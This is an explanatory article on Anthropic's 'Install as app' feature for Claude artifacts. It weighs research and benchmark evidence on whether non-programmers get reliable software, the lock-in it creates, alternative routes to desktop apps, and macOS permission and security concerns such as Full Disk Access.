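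In *An app can be a home-cooked meal* (2020), the novelist Robin Sloan described making a video-messaging app for four family members, with no plans to offer it to anyone else. Sloan compared this to cooking. Most people learn to cook to feed themselves and their families, and nobody thinks they have failed if they never open a restaurant.

A household app can be good without doing much. It only has to work on the family's computers and in the family's language, and the person who made it is usually nearby when something goes wrong.

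Sloan could program, though, and so could Shirky's students. When Sloan's app broke, Sloan could look at the code. The owner of an installed app may have nobody to ask but Claude. Mistakes can also do harm in an app with few users. If a budgeting app adds up the bills wrongly, the family is just as short of money as it would be if millions of people used the app.

### Anthropic's demonstration apps

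Anthropic published five named apps with its announcement:

- Linnet is an image editor with layers, which let the user move a caption without disturbing the photo underneath.
- Phosphor is a file manager, a program for browsing and moving files, with the look of a computer in a film.
- Sift calls on Claude to help it tidy folders.
- Tern is a terminal with Claude alongside to explain commands, so a beginner could ask what a command does before running it.
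- Vitals sits in the menu bar or system tray and shows how hard the computer is working.

Anthropic linked to more examples, which visitors reach through an imitation desktop. The ones Sneddon found included a room planner, a gardening simulation, a to-do list, a map of space junk and Marrow, an atlas of the human body. Sneddon liked the map but thought the to-do list needed more to stand out. Marrow reminded Sneddon of the educational CD-ROMs of the 2000s.

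The apps range from Vitals and Sift, which do jobs for which people usually download a utility, to a layered image editor, which is a large program. They are good evidence that an artifact can do these things.

The apps Anthropic lists are poor evidence of what a beginner will get. People at Anthropic made the five named apps, and one of its engineers made the others. An engineer knows which requests are realistic and can read the code when Claude misunderstands one. Anthropic lists the apps without the prompts or the hours they took, and a company naturally picks its best results for a launch. A beginner who asks for an image editor might get something close to Linnet in an afternoon, or give up with a program that can only crop and rotate.

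### The disputed question

Does someone who cannot read code get software that works and keeps working? A household budgeting app shows why the answer has several parts. The first version works if the owner can type in a few expenses and see the right total. If the family is going to rely on it for a year, it also has to cope with the following:

- Changes. In March the owner asks for a savings account, and the totals for January and February must still be right.
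- Unusual inputs. Someone enters a refund, which is a negative expense, or types 12,50 with a comma.
- Loss of data. The entries must still be there after an update, or the owner must have a copy somewhere else.

An app that passes the first test in five minutes can still fail the others months later. Most of the evidence is about first versions, which are much quicker to study.

### Studies of people who build with AI

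*Vibe coding* (2025), one of the earliest studies, examined videos of people programming through conversation with an AI. It concluded that expertise in programming and AI was essential for doing this well. But everyone in the videos was an experienced programmer. The paper left open how non-programmers would manage, and suggested that what they do might be a different activity altogether.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) covers more kinds of people. It draws on 518 first-hand accounts from 101 pieces of "grey literature", meaning material published outside academic journals. People with no background in software development were able to make usable apps quickly. Many users skipped testing, trusted the code without question or left the checking to the AI. The authors were worried about people who could build a program but not repair it. The review can't show how common failure is, because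 people who write publicly about their projects are not typical and may be more likely to have had either very good or very bad results.

*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who make software this way, divided into non-coders, novices and professional developers. The three groups described their experiences and the quality of the code in broadly similar terms. All of them recognised that the code had weaknesses, but their ability to evaluate it, find faults and confirm that it worked depended on experience. The researchers call this a "perception-action gap".

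This is the most direct comparison between programmers and non-programmers in these studies, and it counts against the stronger versions of the supporters' view. But the researchers asked people about their software without testing it. A non-programmer might rate a budgeting app with a hidden error as highly as a professional rates a sound one, so the similar opinions don't show that the apps were equally good.

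*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a teacher of children aged 6 to 11 who made an app for managing school trips. The teacher wrote a specification, had Google's AI tool build the app, tested it and got the bugs corrected. The AI made significant mistakes, but the paper concludes that such a tool can, "when well used", give non-programmers the apps they need without expert help. The teacher and the AI communicated entirely in Romanian, so the method does not depend on knowing English.

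The teacher is an encouraging but unusual example. The teacher co-authored the study, and had already completed an online course in Google's AI tools and made more than 20 smaller projects. Few people who open Claude to make a meal planner will start by writing a specification.

*Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a review by clinicians with differing amounts of programming experience, reports "early promise" from colleagues with little or none who tried to make digital health apps. It includes important caveats and sets out basic skills that a clinician should learn first.

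Skill seems to matter even when the AI writes all the code. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) states its main finding in its title. The finding about writing favors the view that people who do not program can make their own software, because many of them can clearly describe what they want. The finding about computer science suggests that knowing how to code is still an advantage when no coding is required.

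### Benchmarks that test whole apps

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Most coding benchmarks test whether a model can write a single function or repair an existing program. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) asked models to build complete web applications from short, non-technical descriptions. They wrote 100 descriptions, including one for a habit tracker, and kept 50 for the main test.

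Each model worked alone for up to five hours on each app. Another AI then opened the finished app in a browser and clicked through a set of tasks, such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. An app passed a task if at least 90% of its steps worked. Apps made by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of 16 models, passed 61.8% of tasks on average. Those made by Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.6%.

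Scores varied with the kind of app:

| Kind of app | Example | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For personal use | Habit tracker | 76.9% | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| For a new business | Parking reservations | 62.5% | 63.1% | 29.9% |
| For use inside a company | Approval of purchases | 49.4% | 50.7% | 18.6% |

On average, the models did best at personal apps, the kind the supporters have in mind. The main test included only 12 of them, so Claude's lower score on them may be due to chance.

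The results were more uneven than the averages suggest. The five best models built 250 apps in total, of which 32 failed every task and 22 passed every task. In most of the rest, some features worked and others did not. A user can tell at once when an app fails completely, but may take longer to notice a partial failure.

Models have improved greatly since then. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a results page from the company that runs the benchmark, reports that this Anthropic model scored 90.35% in June. In November Vals AI marked the same apps again under a stricter rule, which requires every step of a task to work, and the score fell to 75.30%. Vals AI had also removed failures caused by its own testing program, which should have raised the score, so the drop suggests that many features in these apps nearly worked but had a fault.

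Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) gives the results up to 3 December under the stricter rule. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 83.52%, and Claude Opus 5.5, the model that built Storage Lens for Viticci, scored 78.49%. In an app with ten tested features, Fable 5.2 would on average get one or two at least partly wrong. No model consistently produces apps that pass every test.

These scores are hard to convert into a forecast for an installed app. The benchmark is in several ways harder than what a family would ask for. The models had to set up a database and often a login system, which Claude provides for an artifact. Some apps also had to connect to email or payments. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.3% on apps that needed neither and 29.6% on those that needed both.

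In other ways the benchmark is easier. Its descriptions cover everything the tests check, while Viticci asked for Storage Lens in one sentence. Opus 5.5 also spent an average of 1 hour 36 minutes on each benchmark task, compared with a few minutes on the first version of Storage Lens. But nobody told the models what was wrong and let them try again, as a user would.

Tran and colleagues found that models that opened their own apps in a browser more often while building them tended to score higher. This is a correlation and may have other causes, but asking Claude to try every button before it finishes takes little effort. The researchers also had three models build the same six apps five times each. Scores varied between attempts, mostly because the apps themselves differed and only a little because of the marking. Two people who type the same request may therefore get apps of different quality,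 and someone with a bad first version could reasonably start again in a new conversation.

### Trials of the feature

Published trials of "Install as app" are few, and experienced technology writers wrote them. Viticci built Storage Lens, and Sneddon tried Anthropic's examples.

Finishing an app can take much longer than making the first version. *Lessons from a Seven-Day Claude Grind* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a week of design changes to a companion app for Apple's Reminders. Voorhees, the managing editor of MacStories, called the results excellent, but the app was still only "nearly finished" at the end. It was not an installed artifact, because Voorhees was writing four days before the feature came out. It also needed more polishing than a chore chart would, because a professional reviewer wanted to be proud of it.

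None of these writers is a beginner. Their trials confirm that Claude can quickly produce a working first version, but the feature was only eleven days old by 5 December, so the writers could not test how well an app still works after six months of use.

### What happens after the first version

Software changes as people keep using it, and repeated changes can make the code worse. The benchmark *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has AI models write a program and then update it to meet a series of new requirements. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 extended the same program over eight rounds. The main function, which directs the rest of the program, grew from 38 lines to 240. The number of separate paths through it, a common measure of code complexity, rose from 13 to 92.

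The program had to accept seven options, each of which the user could type in two ways. Claude wrote separate code for both ways of typing every option, where a tidy programmer would have written one piece of code to handle both and used it seven times. If a later request changes how options work, Claude has to change the code in 14 places and may miss one.

A person judging the program by using it would not have noticed any of this. Longer code is not a fault in itself, and the example doesn't show that the program stopped working, but each new change becomes a little riskier. A budgeting app could develop the same problem if it gains a savings account, a second currency and a holiday fund over a few months. Vibe Code Bench does not measure this, because its models build each app once and are never asked to change it. The paper states that passing its tests does not make code secure or easy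 to maintain.

Unusual inputs have had more attention. Tran and colleagues tested some, but only those that followed from the description. No benchmark includes a family's own oddities, such as a child's pocket money paid in two currencies, so the owner has to think of them or run into them.

Loss of data is the hardest of these problems to undo. Vibe Code Bench tests an app soon after the model has built it, so it can't show whether a year of entries would survive. A non-programmer could easily lose data from a legacy artifact, an older kind that Anthropic says saves nothing until its owner publishes it. Unpublishing the artifact permanently deletes everything it has stored, according to Anthropic, so someone who unpublished a journal to keep it private would lose all its entries.

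New artifacts can save data without being published, which removes the first of these traps. A careful owner could still ask Claude to add a button that exports all the entries to a file, and press it once a month. The request takes one sentence, but the owner has to know to make it, and most people start making backups only after they have lost something.

### Can users find errors in code they cannot read?

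Critics object that someone who can't read code can't find its errors. They can point to the survey's finding that checking depends on experience, and to the many people in the grey-literature review who skipped testing. A professional who suspects that a budgeting app handles refunds badly can read the code that processes them, while an owner who can't program may never suspect a problem.

The supporters can reply that users don't need to read code to see that a button does nothing, and can then describe the problem for Claude to repair. The study on writing skills makes a similar point about programs with windows and buttons, which can be hard for a person to write but easy to judge by looking and clicking. Anthropic has claimed since 2025 that Claude can debug and improve its own code as the user works with it. When an artifact shows an error message, a button labelled "Try fixing with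 Claude" copies the details into the conversation, though Anthropic warns that the repair may not succeed.

The benchmark gives this reply some support. Tran and colleagues found that 46.7% of the failures in apps that had started properly were features in the description that the model had left out. Another 20.4% were problems with signing in or with the user's role, and in 14.8% the app blocked something it should have allowed. A user would notice most of these. Wrong data and faulty calculations behind the scenes made up only 1.9%.

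That last figure is probably too low, because the testers could only see what appeared on the screen. They may pass an app that shows a wrong but believable number. Suppose a budgeting app works out average monthly spending by dividing the year's total so far by 12. At the end of April, with four months of entries, the average will be a third of what it should be. Nothing looks broken, so a family using the app may believe it spends less than it does.

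The owner can still catch this without reading code, by giving the app a problem with a known answer. They could enter January's expenses from a bank statement and check the total, then enter a refund and see whether the total goes down. For a disk-space analyser, they could compare its figures with those in the Mac's own settings. The owner may well know enough about household money or the computer to make these checks.

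Testing by hand has limits too. When people independently tested 18 of the benchmark's apps from the same written steps, any two of them agreed on about 89% to 94% of the results. Those testers had instructions and practice, while someone trying out their own app has neither and tends to use it the way they imagined when they asked for it.

Repairs can also cause new errors. An owner who asks Claude to fix the refunds should check the totals again afterwards, and a short list of such checks helps. If a change makes things worse, the owner can edit an earlier message, and Claude will continue from there with a separate version of the artifact.

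So the reply is strong for a timer, a room planner or a set of flashcards, where the owner can see almost everything the program does. It is weaker for an app that calculates or keeps records, and weakest for one that has changed many times. Non-programmers can find many of the errors in these apps, but only if they test them habitually, and the studies suggest many people do not.

### A study that would settle it

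A useful study would follow, for several months, people who have never programmed. Researchers might recruit 300 of them and ask 150, chosen at random, to make a household budgeting app with "Install as app". The other 150 would use a ready-made spreadsheet or budgeting program. A third group, made up of programmers, would make the same app with Claude without writing any code, to show how much programming knowledge helps.

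Experts would first test each app with a hidden list of checks, covering cases such as refunds, commas and an expense on 29 February. Over the following months, every participant would request the same few changes, such as a second account and a new currency, and the experts would repeat their checks after each one. They would record how many errors each app had, how many its owner had noticed and how many Claude had repaired. At the end, they would count the missing entries and the apps that people still used.

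The researchers would also need to note which model built each app, because Anthropic may replace that model before the study ends. Time matters as well, because an app that takes ten evenings to get right is not worth the time for someone who could have had a decent spreadsheet in one.

If the non-programmers' apps were still about as accurate as the spreadsheets after six months, and people preferred them, the supporters would have a very strong case. If the apps began well but gathered errors with each change, the feature would suit small tools that people can throw away and ask for again. If the owners missed most of the errors the experts found, the critics would be right that using a program is not enough to check it.

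## The view that it ties people's software to one company

Critics of "Install as app" say it creates lock-in, meaning that people can't leave a product without losing something they rely on. A family's budgeting app, for example, may depend on Anthropic every time someone opens it. Defenders reply that Anthropic does useful work for these apps at no extra charge, and that users can copy the code and take it elsewhere, though this second reply is much stronger for some apps than for others.

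### When an app will not open

An installed app opens only if the Claude desktop app is on the computer, the user has signed in and the internet is working. A forgotten password, a flight without wifi or a fault at Anthropic would therefore keep a kitchen timer from opening, even though a web page can count to ten minutes offline in any browser. The criticism is weaker for an app that summarises the morning's email, because that app could not work offline anyway.

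Anyone who shares an app passes these requirements on to the people who use it. If someone makes a chore chart for their flat, every flatmate who wants to use it has a reason to sign up with Anthropic, though the accounts can be free.

The dependence also grows with use. Few people would keep a Claude account just for a timer, but a shop that runs its orders, rota and stock list on installed apps would have to replace three tools before it could leave. Anthropic can change the terms in the meantime because the feature is in beta. In September it turned older artifacts into "legacy" artifacts, which their owners probably cannot install.

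### The critics in the press

Viticci wrote that the feature rests on "some clever engineering and savvy lock-in strategy". Viticci thinks Anthropic could turn Apple's ecosystem into Claude's as people fill their Macs with tools that run only through Claude. The article's conclusion, which Six Colors quotes, describes a lock-in system built "around Claude's identity and capabilities". Identity presumably means the user's account, and the capabilities would include the AI model and the desktop functions that the Claude desktop app performs for each installed app.

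Viticci addressed this warning to Apple, which could lose its hold on Mac users. The article is therefore stronger evidence that the lock-in exists than that it will harm the people who make the apps. Those people might be no worse off in Claude's ecosystem than in Apple's.

Sneddon asked in a line above the headline whether this was the first brick in "a new walled garden", a closed system whose owner decides what people can do inside it. The article is partly a joke. Sneddon coined the name "Claudeware" for the apps and, tired of daily emails from AI agents about somebody's latest software project, hoped the apps would stay inside the walled garden.

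Sneddon worries that AI companies will gradually make people dependent on renting access to computing. One beta feature is weak evidence for such a large change. Its users still own their computers, can run any other program and can use the feature without paying. But the kitchen timer does fit the pattern, because it has to contact a company's servers before it opens, which a timer downloaded ten years ago would not need to do.

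The most negative advice came on the day of the release, when AppleInsider wrote in the summary of *Claude can now turn artifacts into semi-independent Mac apps* (2026) that "a major caveat" makes the apps "worth avoiding altogether". That is too sweeping for small tools. Someone who loses a flashcard app they were trying out has lost a few minutes' work, a much smaller problem than a business being unable to reach its customer records.

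### Web pages dressed as Mac apps

Viticci also complains about quality, starting with the imitation Liquid Glass in Storage Lens. In a passage that Tsai quotes, Viticci calls the whole arrangement "the opposite of what native Apple app development should" represent, at least in theory.

The objection concerns how an app behaves as well as how it looks. macOS automatically gives a native app many small features, such as standard menus, familiar keyboard commands and text fields that work as they do elsewhere on the Mac. In a web page, Claude has to write its own version of many of these or leave them out. A person may not notice that one is missing until a familiar keyboard shortcut does nothing.

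Google's AI assistant, Gemini, allows a rough comparison. A writer at MacStories had been using it through a homemade web app, a website that Safari opens in its own window. When Google released a Mac app written in Swift, the writer tried it briefly and judged it "a cut above" the homemade version. The writer was pleased that Google had used Swift, but also liked the small window that opens from the menu bar or with a global shortcut. An installed app can also have a menu bar icon and a shortcut, so some of what people like about native apps does not require native code.

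Many people already accept web technology on their desktops, in programs such as Slack. The objection matters most for software that a person uses for hours a day, such as a writing program, or that has to please strangers. It matters less for a chore chart that only three flatmates use.

### What Anthropic provides in return

The defenders' first reply is that the dependence buys something. Cornelißen points out that the user does not have to package or sign the app, get an API key or set up a separate login. Each of these would otherwise cost time or money:

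- **Signing.** A developer who wants to give a Mac app to other people without triggering warnings normally joins Apple's developer programme, which has long cost $99 a year in the United States.
- **Hosting.** A web page that several people use has to be on a server. Free services exist, but someone has to choose one and keep the page up to date.
- **AI.** The maker of an independent app that calls a model normally pays for everybody's requests, while an installed app uses each person's own Claude plan.

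This is a good offer for a shop owner who already pays for Claude, but less good for someone who would otherwise have no subscription. The free plan is enough for a timer, but probably not for an app that needs connectors or saved data. Foroudian lists the Pro plan at $20 a month, or $17 with annual billing. A family that took out Pro only to keep its budget in an installed app would pay at least $204 a year for something a free spreadsheet can do.

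The reply also does not explain why an app has to stop working offline. Anthropic could sign and host apps and still let the simple ones open without a connection. Loading the page from a server each time does give everyone the latest version and let an owner withdraw a shared app, but these advantages matter much more for a company's order tracker than for a private timer.

### What a user can copy out

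The second reply is that users can take their code elsewhere. Storage Lens, for example, is a single HTML file, which any browser can open. Even if Anthropic removed every export button, a user could ask Claude to print the file's contents in the conversation and save them.

People were already running artifacts outside Claude before "Install as app" existed. On Product Hunt, a site where people present new software, the maker of a Mac program called Claude Artifact Player said it runs saved artifacts offline. When a visitor asked about artifacts that make API calls (requests to an outside service), the maker answered that the artifact would still open offline but the calls would fail.

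Claude has written some artifacts in React, and a browser can't run their saved files by itself. The player in the same discussion therefore includes React and Babel, a tool that converts React code into a form a browser can run. Anyone who might want to move an app later can avoid needing these tools by asking Claude at the start for a single plain HTML file.

The next table compares an installed app with a copy of its HTML file opened in an ordinary browser. The right-hand column follows from how installed apps run, so an individual app could behave differently.

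| What the installed app does | What happens in the copy |
| --- | --- |
| Does sums, draws charts, plays sounds | Still works, even offline |
| Opens a file that the user picks | Still works |
| Asks Claude a question | Fails |
| Reads email or a calendar through a connector | Fails |
| Saves entries in artifact storage | Fails, and the old entries are missing |
| Sends notifications | Probably fails until someone rewrites that part |
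| Uses the menu bar or a global shortcut | Fails |
| Reads the disk or runs other programs | Fails |

Maria's timer would lose only its end-of-session message. Storage Lens would still open with its imitation glass look, but it would show no figures because the Claude desktop app takes the measurements. The order tracker would show an empty list.

In mid-2025, users who copied the HTML file of an ordinary calculator or game still got the whole program. Anthropic says artifacts gained persistent storage and support for MCP, the technical standard behind connectors, on 21 October 2025. "Install as app" then added desktop functions. Each addition made artifacts more useful but put another part of the app outside the file that users can take with them.

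Some of the missing functions are harder to replace than others. Another AI tool could rewrite the budgeting app to save its entries in the browser, probably in a few minutes, but it could not recover two years of expenses that exist only in Anthropic's storage. The order tracker loses more functions, but its data is safer because the orders are still in the shop's mailbox.

So a button that exports every entry reduces lock-in more than a copy of the code does. The owner can describe a budgeting app again to Claude or a competitor, but they can't recall 700 expenses from memory. The app also gets harder to describe over time. After 40 small changes, it contains many decisions its owner has forgotten, and a saved copy of the code would help a new tool reproduce them.

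### Cancelling a subscription

Cancelling Claude Pro does not by itself stop an installed app. The user moves to the free plan, which includes "Install as app" and, according to Foroudian, lets them create artifacts. Storage Lens should therefore still open, measure the disk and accept changes.

Apps that rely on paid functions are more at risk. If Anthropic's earlier rules for artifacts apply, the order tracker would lose its link to the owner's email and the budgeting app would lose its storage. It is unclear whether Anthropic keeps the budget entries in case the family subscribes again, so the family should export them before cancelling. Apps that call Claude would reach their usage limits sooner on the free plan.

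If a user closes their account, an installed app has no artifact to load, and its icon opens nothing. The same would presumably happen if an employee left a company and lost access to its Team plan. An employee who has made a useful private tool at work might want to keep a copy of its code, if the employer agrees.

### Four ways to get a desktop app without programming

"Install as app" is one of several ways to get an icon and a window without writing code, and the others involve different kinds of dependence.

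| Route | What the user does | What the app can reach | Cost | After the subscription ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install as app | Describes the app to Claude and installs it | Browser functions, and more with permission, up to all the user's files | Nothing beyond the Claude plan, which can be free | Opens on the free plan, perhaps without connectors or saved data |
| Website installed from a browser | Opens a site and chooses the browser's install command | What the browser allows | Nothing, unless the site charges | Works for as long as the site does |
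| Glaze | Describes the app to Raycast's tool | Web functions, plus Mac functions through Swift code | Set by Raycast | Depends on Raycast's terms |
| Native app from Claude Code | Describes the app, sets up developer tools and tests the result | Whatever the system and the user allow | A paid Claude plan while building | Keeps working, except for any part that calls Claude |

Installing a website is the easiest option if a suitable one exists. Safari's command for this is "Add to Dock", and Chrome and Edge have similar commands on Macs and Windows PCs. The installed site then works without the Claude desktop app. It can also work offline if its developer has added offline support, though many have not.

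Someone who has made their own page has to either put it online first or keep the HTML file on the computer and double-click it. The file opens in a browser tab and has no icon of its own, but for a calculator it may be the best choice. It costs nothing, works offline and will probably still open in ten years. The main limit of both methods is that a browser page has little access to the computer. It can open a file the user selects, but it can't sort the Downloads folder every evening.

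Of the four products, Glaze is the most similar to "Install as app". Its apps use the browser component in macOS rather than one from another program, so Raycast could in principle let them run independently. Whether they still run after a customer stops paying depends on Raycast's terms, which a buyer should check along with the price. According to Viticci, Glaze builds its apps with React, which makes the code harder to move than a single HTML file.

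A native app is the most independent but takes the most work. Claude Code needs a paid plan (Leviim, *Claude Desktop Download and Install Guide*, 2026), while ordinary chat with Claude is free. The user also needs Apple's developer tools, which are free but not designed for beginners. Once the app works, it no longer depends on Claude. Someone could pay $20 for one month of Pro, build a disk-space analyser, cancel the plan, and keep using the app until a new version of macOS breaks it.

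The published successes with this route come from people who can program. heise online's *When AI programs a Mac app* reports on Context, a complex Mac app that Claude Code wrote almost entirely by itself. Its developer, Indragie Karunaratne, had made Mac apps before and could judge whether the code was sensible.

In *how good is claude really*, Panaitiu describes how much guidance an app can need. Users of Panaitiu's Mac app, which keeps a small live view of another window on the screen, wanted it to show several views at once and to alert them when a window's contents stopped changing, or changed after a long pause. Claude could not add either feature properly from a short request. Panaitiu had to explain how the views should overlap and which of Apple's functions to use, and afterwards the code "needed a lot of review, testing and manual fixing". Panaitiu still thought the help was worthwhile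 because it provided the motivation to finish.

A beginner can't tell Claude which of Apple's functions to use. Newer models need less of this help, and a beginner might well get Claude to build a simple native timer today. For anything larger, "Install as app" has an advantage because Claude writes a web page, which is quick to change and needs no developer tools.

A user can also combine the routes. They could start with an artifact, use it for a month to find out what they want, and then give the finished HTML file to Claude Code and ask for an independent desktop program. Claude Code would have to replace the parts that depend on the Claude desktop app, but by then the user would know what the program should do, which is often the hardest thing to explain.

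### Rivals from other AI companies

Lock-in does less harm when a good alternative is easy to reach. Willison keeps a list of posts about "prompt-to-app" tools, which build a working application from a written request. Besides Claude's artifacts, the list includes Lovable, Vercel v0, Val Town's Townie, Fly.io's Phoenix.new and GitHub Spark. Spark, which entered public preview in 2025, is the closest of these to a rival from one of the largest technology companies, because Microsoft owns GitHub. Google's AI Studio can also build a whole app from a description, as it did with the Romanian-speaking teacher's school-trip app.

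These two tools make web apps. A user can install one on the desktop from a browser, but the app still has only a browser's access to the computer. The tools are therefore an alternative to "Install as app" for making a habit tracker, but not for making a program that tidies folders.

Competing tools also create lock-in. An app that relies on GitHub for its login and storage would lose both if its owner moved it elsewhere, just as an artifact would. Competition protects users best if they can take their data with them. For example, a family that has exported its expenses to a spreadsheet file can use that file with any of these tools.

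### Is this a first step towards disrupting the App Store?

Viticci had long expected an AI company to use its models' coding ability "to disrupt the App Store", and he sees this release as Anthropic's first step. According to the conclusion that Six Colors quotes, Anthropic bypassed the App Store and notarization, Apple's automated check of Mac programs distributed outside it.

Apple has always let Mac users download programs from the web instead of its store. The Claude desktop app comes from Anthropic's website, so Apple's store review rules do not apply to it. The newer development is that a person can get a simple utility that no developer made for sale.

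Apple has much more control on the iPhone, where the App Store does most of its business. "Install as app" does not work on phones. Artifacts with built-in AI have run in Claude's iPhone and Android apps since 21 July 2025, according to Anthropic, but on phones they run only inside Claude.

Under Apple's App Review Guidelines, as they stood in 2025, Anthropic could not bring the whole feature to the iPhone's App Store without Apple's permission. An app may not download code that changes its features. There is an exception for small web-based programs, including mini apps and games, inside a larger app, but the larger app needs Apple's permission before it gives them access to the iPhone's native functions. The Claude desktop app gives web pages that kind of access on a computer. For now, then, Viticci's claim is about Macs.

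There is some evidence that people will make an app instead of looking for one. In 2024 Willison quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had been using artifacts to help his children learn, including one that illustrates fractions. Narayanan found it "far easier to create an app on-demand" than to search the App Store, and called 95% of children's learning apps "addictive garbage". Sarwar, who spent two weeks making utilities, is another example. But Narayanan and Sarwar are both enthusiasts with unusual technical confidence, and neither says how much money they would otherwise have spent.

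Small utilities that do one visible job are probably most at risk. Anthropic's own demonstrations include a system monitor and a folder organiser, and people already pay for both kinds of program. Tsai's products show how much the risk could vary even for one developer. ToothFairy connects a pair of AirPods to a Mac with a single click, a job that is easy to describe in a sentence. SpamSieve filters junk mail in Apple Mail, Outlook and several other programs. A customer could ask Claude for a spam filter too, but would have to trust it not to hide an important message, and would have to find out for themselves when one of the mail programs changed.

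AI also helps the developers who sell apps. Panaitiu had been too busy to add some features that customers had asked for, and used Claude to add them. If thousands of developers do the same, paid apps will improve faster and be harder to match with a homemade copy.

The number of new apps in the store is a poor test of Viticci's claim, because coding agents could increase releases even while homemade tools reduced sales. Apps made with "Install as app" don't go through the store, so they wouldn't appear in its figures. Sales in 2026 can't test the claim either, because the feature came out only five weeks before the end of the year and is still in beta.

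Snell argues at Six Colors that Apple urgently needs its own simple app-building tools that "don't look like Xcode", Apple's program for professional developers. With such tools, people could make native apps without Claude, which would weaken Anthropic's lock-in. But this would not help developers who sell simple utilities, since their customers could make those with Apple's tools instead.

### How to measure the dependence

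Researchers could measure much of the lock-in directly. They might collect 200 installed apps that ordinary users have opened at least once a week for three months, copy the code, and run each app on a computer without Claude to see whether it still does its main job. They would then give the apps that failed to a competing AI tool and record how long it took to restore them and whether the users got their data back.

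If most of the apps worked again within an hour with their data intact, the dependence would be an inconvenience. If people regularly lost records, or gave up and went back to paying for Claude, the critics would be right to call it a trap. The result would depend a lot on the mix of apps, because timers and calculators would do well, while tools that read email and keep customer lists would do badly.

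Anthropic could answer some of the questions without any study by letting simple apps open offline, offering a button that exports an artifact's stored data, and promising advance notice before it changes or withdraws the feature. Business customers in particular might ask for this notice before they build anything important.

Testing the App Store claim would require sales figures for particular kinds of software. If Viticci is right, disk analysers, timers and system monitors should lose sales first, while sales of large programs such as video editors hold steady. The figures would need to cover at least a year after the release and include sales from developers' own websites, where many makers of Mac utilities earn their money.

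An owner can run a smaller version of the first test in ten minutes by saving the HTML file, turning off the wifi, opening the file in a browser and seeing what is missing. For the shop, a better test might be to quit Claude on a quiet morning and try to send out the day's orders straight from the mailbox.

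## The view that it exposes computers to unreviewed code

Security critics object that "Install as app" can open a whole computer to a program whose code no person has read. Anthropic does not review the apps, and most people who make them can't review the code themselves. Defenders answer that an app gets this access only if the user agrees and the app is either the user's own or from their organisation.

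### Tsai's objection

macOS normally decides program by program who may open protected data. If a user lets a backup program read their messages, a game on the same Mac still can't. Apple calls this system Transparency, Consent and Control.

Installed apps don't fit well with the Mac's app-by-app permissions, because the Claude desktop app does their work for them. Tsai calls this an "anti-pattern", a programmer's word for a common solution that causes trouble. To give one small app access to something on the Mac, the user has to give that access to the Claude desktop app, which can then pass it to every other installed app.

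Suppose a user gives Claude access to the whole disk so that Storage Lens can measure it, and later installs a flashcard app. If the flashcard app tried to read the user's email, macOS would attribute the request to Claude, which the user has already approved.

Claude should still refuse, because it keeps separate permissions for each installed app and the flashcards don't have full computer access. But Anthropic's check is now the only one between the flashcards and the email, so if it fails, macOS won't catch the mistake.

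Tsai also suspects that a bug might let another program get access by pretending to be an installed app. No one has found such a bug. Only a signed copy of Claude can start the notification helper in Storage Lens, which guards the helper against impostors, but we can't tell from that how carefully Claude checks which app is asking for a file.

The objection applies mainly to Macs. On Windows, an ordinary desktop program can normally read all of its user's files, so Claude's own permissions are the main barrier with or without Tsai's problem.

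### Full Disk Access and macOS 27.3

Storage Lens would need the macOS setting Full Disk Access to measure everything. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, a support page from 16 November 2026, warns that a program with this setting can reach messages, emails, photos and the data of other users of the same Mac. The program can read, change, delete and export all of this without asking.

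Until now the setting has been all or nothing. In macOS 27.3, when most programs request it, users will choose between allowing access to specific protected folders and allowing access to the whole disk. Programs with a special reason to access everything, such as backup software, can apply to Apple to keep the all-or-nothing request.

Apple is also splitting a related permission, which lets programs control other programs. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, cites 9to5Mac's explanation that one part will be for assistive technology, such as screen readers, and the other for automation. With the automation permission, a user could let a tool control Mail but not Messages. Pandey (2026), in *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access*, presents the changes as limits on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for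 a user.

Giving a program the whole disk will take some determination. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, lists the steps in the test version:

1. The user finds the program on the disk and adds it to a list in System Settings.
2. macOS offers "Choose Folders" as the default button. The user has to click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
3. The user clicks a separate red "OK" button for each kind of data at risk.
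4. The user turns on the access, enters a password and confirms the change.

Afterwards, the settings permanently show a red stop sign beside the program's name.

Someone who installs utilities from ten developers would go through these steps for each one that needs access to the whole disk, but with ten apps installed through Claude, they would do it only once, for Claude. Each further app would show only Claude's own request. This is why Tsai complains that Apple has just made it harder to give ordinary programs access, while Claude makes "an end run around the protections".

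"End run" is slightly too strong, because the new choice can also limit installed apps. If a user gives Claude access only to the protected folders it needs, no installed app should be able to open the others, even if Claude allows it. But the same limit applies to every app, so it has to be loose enough for the one that needs the most access. Once Claude is given access to the whole disk for Storage Lens, macOS also stops protecting those folders from a file organiser that needs only one of them.

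Existing users may never see the choice, because Apple told developers that permissions users have already granted will stay in effect. Anyone who gave Claude Full Disk Access under an earlier version has to remove it and add it again to get the narrower options.

The new system has gaps too. Tsai points out that a program can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones it can access. If a user gave Claude access to only three folders, Storage Lens might show a disk that looks half empty without indicating that anything was missing. Tsai also wants a read-only option, which Claude's permission levels lack too. John Gruber, a longtime Apple writer whom Tsai quotes, was more positive and thought the changes gave users more control over their Macs.

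macOS 27.3 had not left testing by early December. Apple sent developers a third beta on 30 November, as reported by Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases macOS 27.3 Golden Gate Beta 3 to Developers [Download]*. A release candidate followed on 7 December. According to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026), Apple will release that version to the public if nobody finds further bugs. Until then, most people who install an app on a Mac still have the old all-or-nothing setting.

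### A mistake that damages files

The simplest danger is a bug that does harm without any attacker. Suppose an app with full computer access gathers photos from several folders into one. Cameras reuse file names, so two different photos may both be called IMG_0001.jpg. If Claude's code doesn't check for this, the second photo may replace the first, and the app will report that it moved both.

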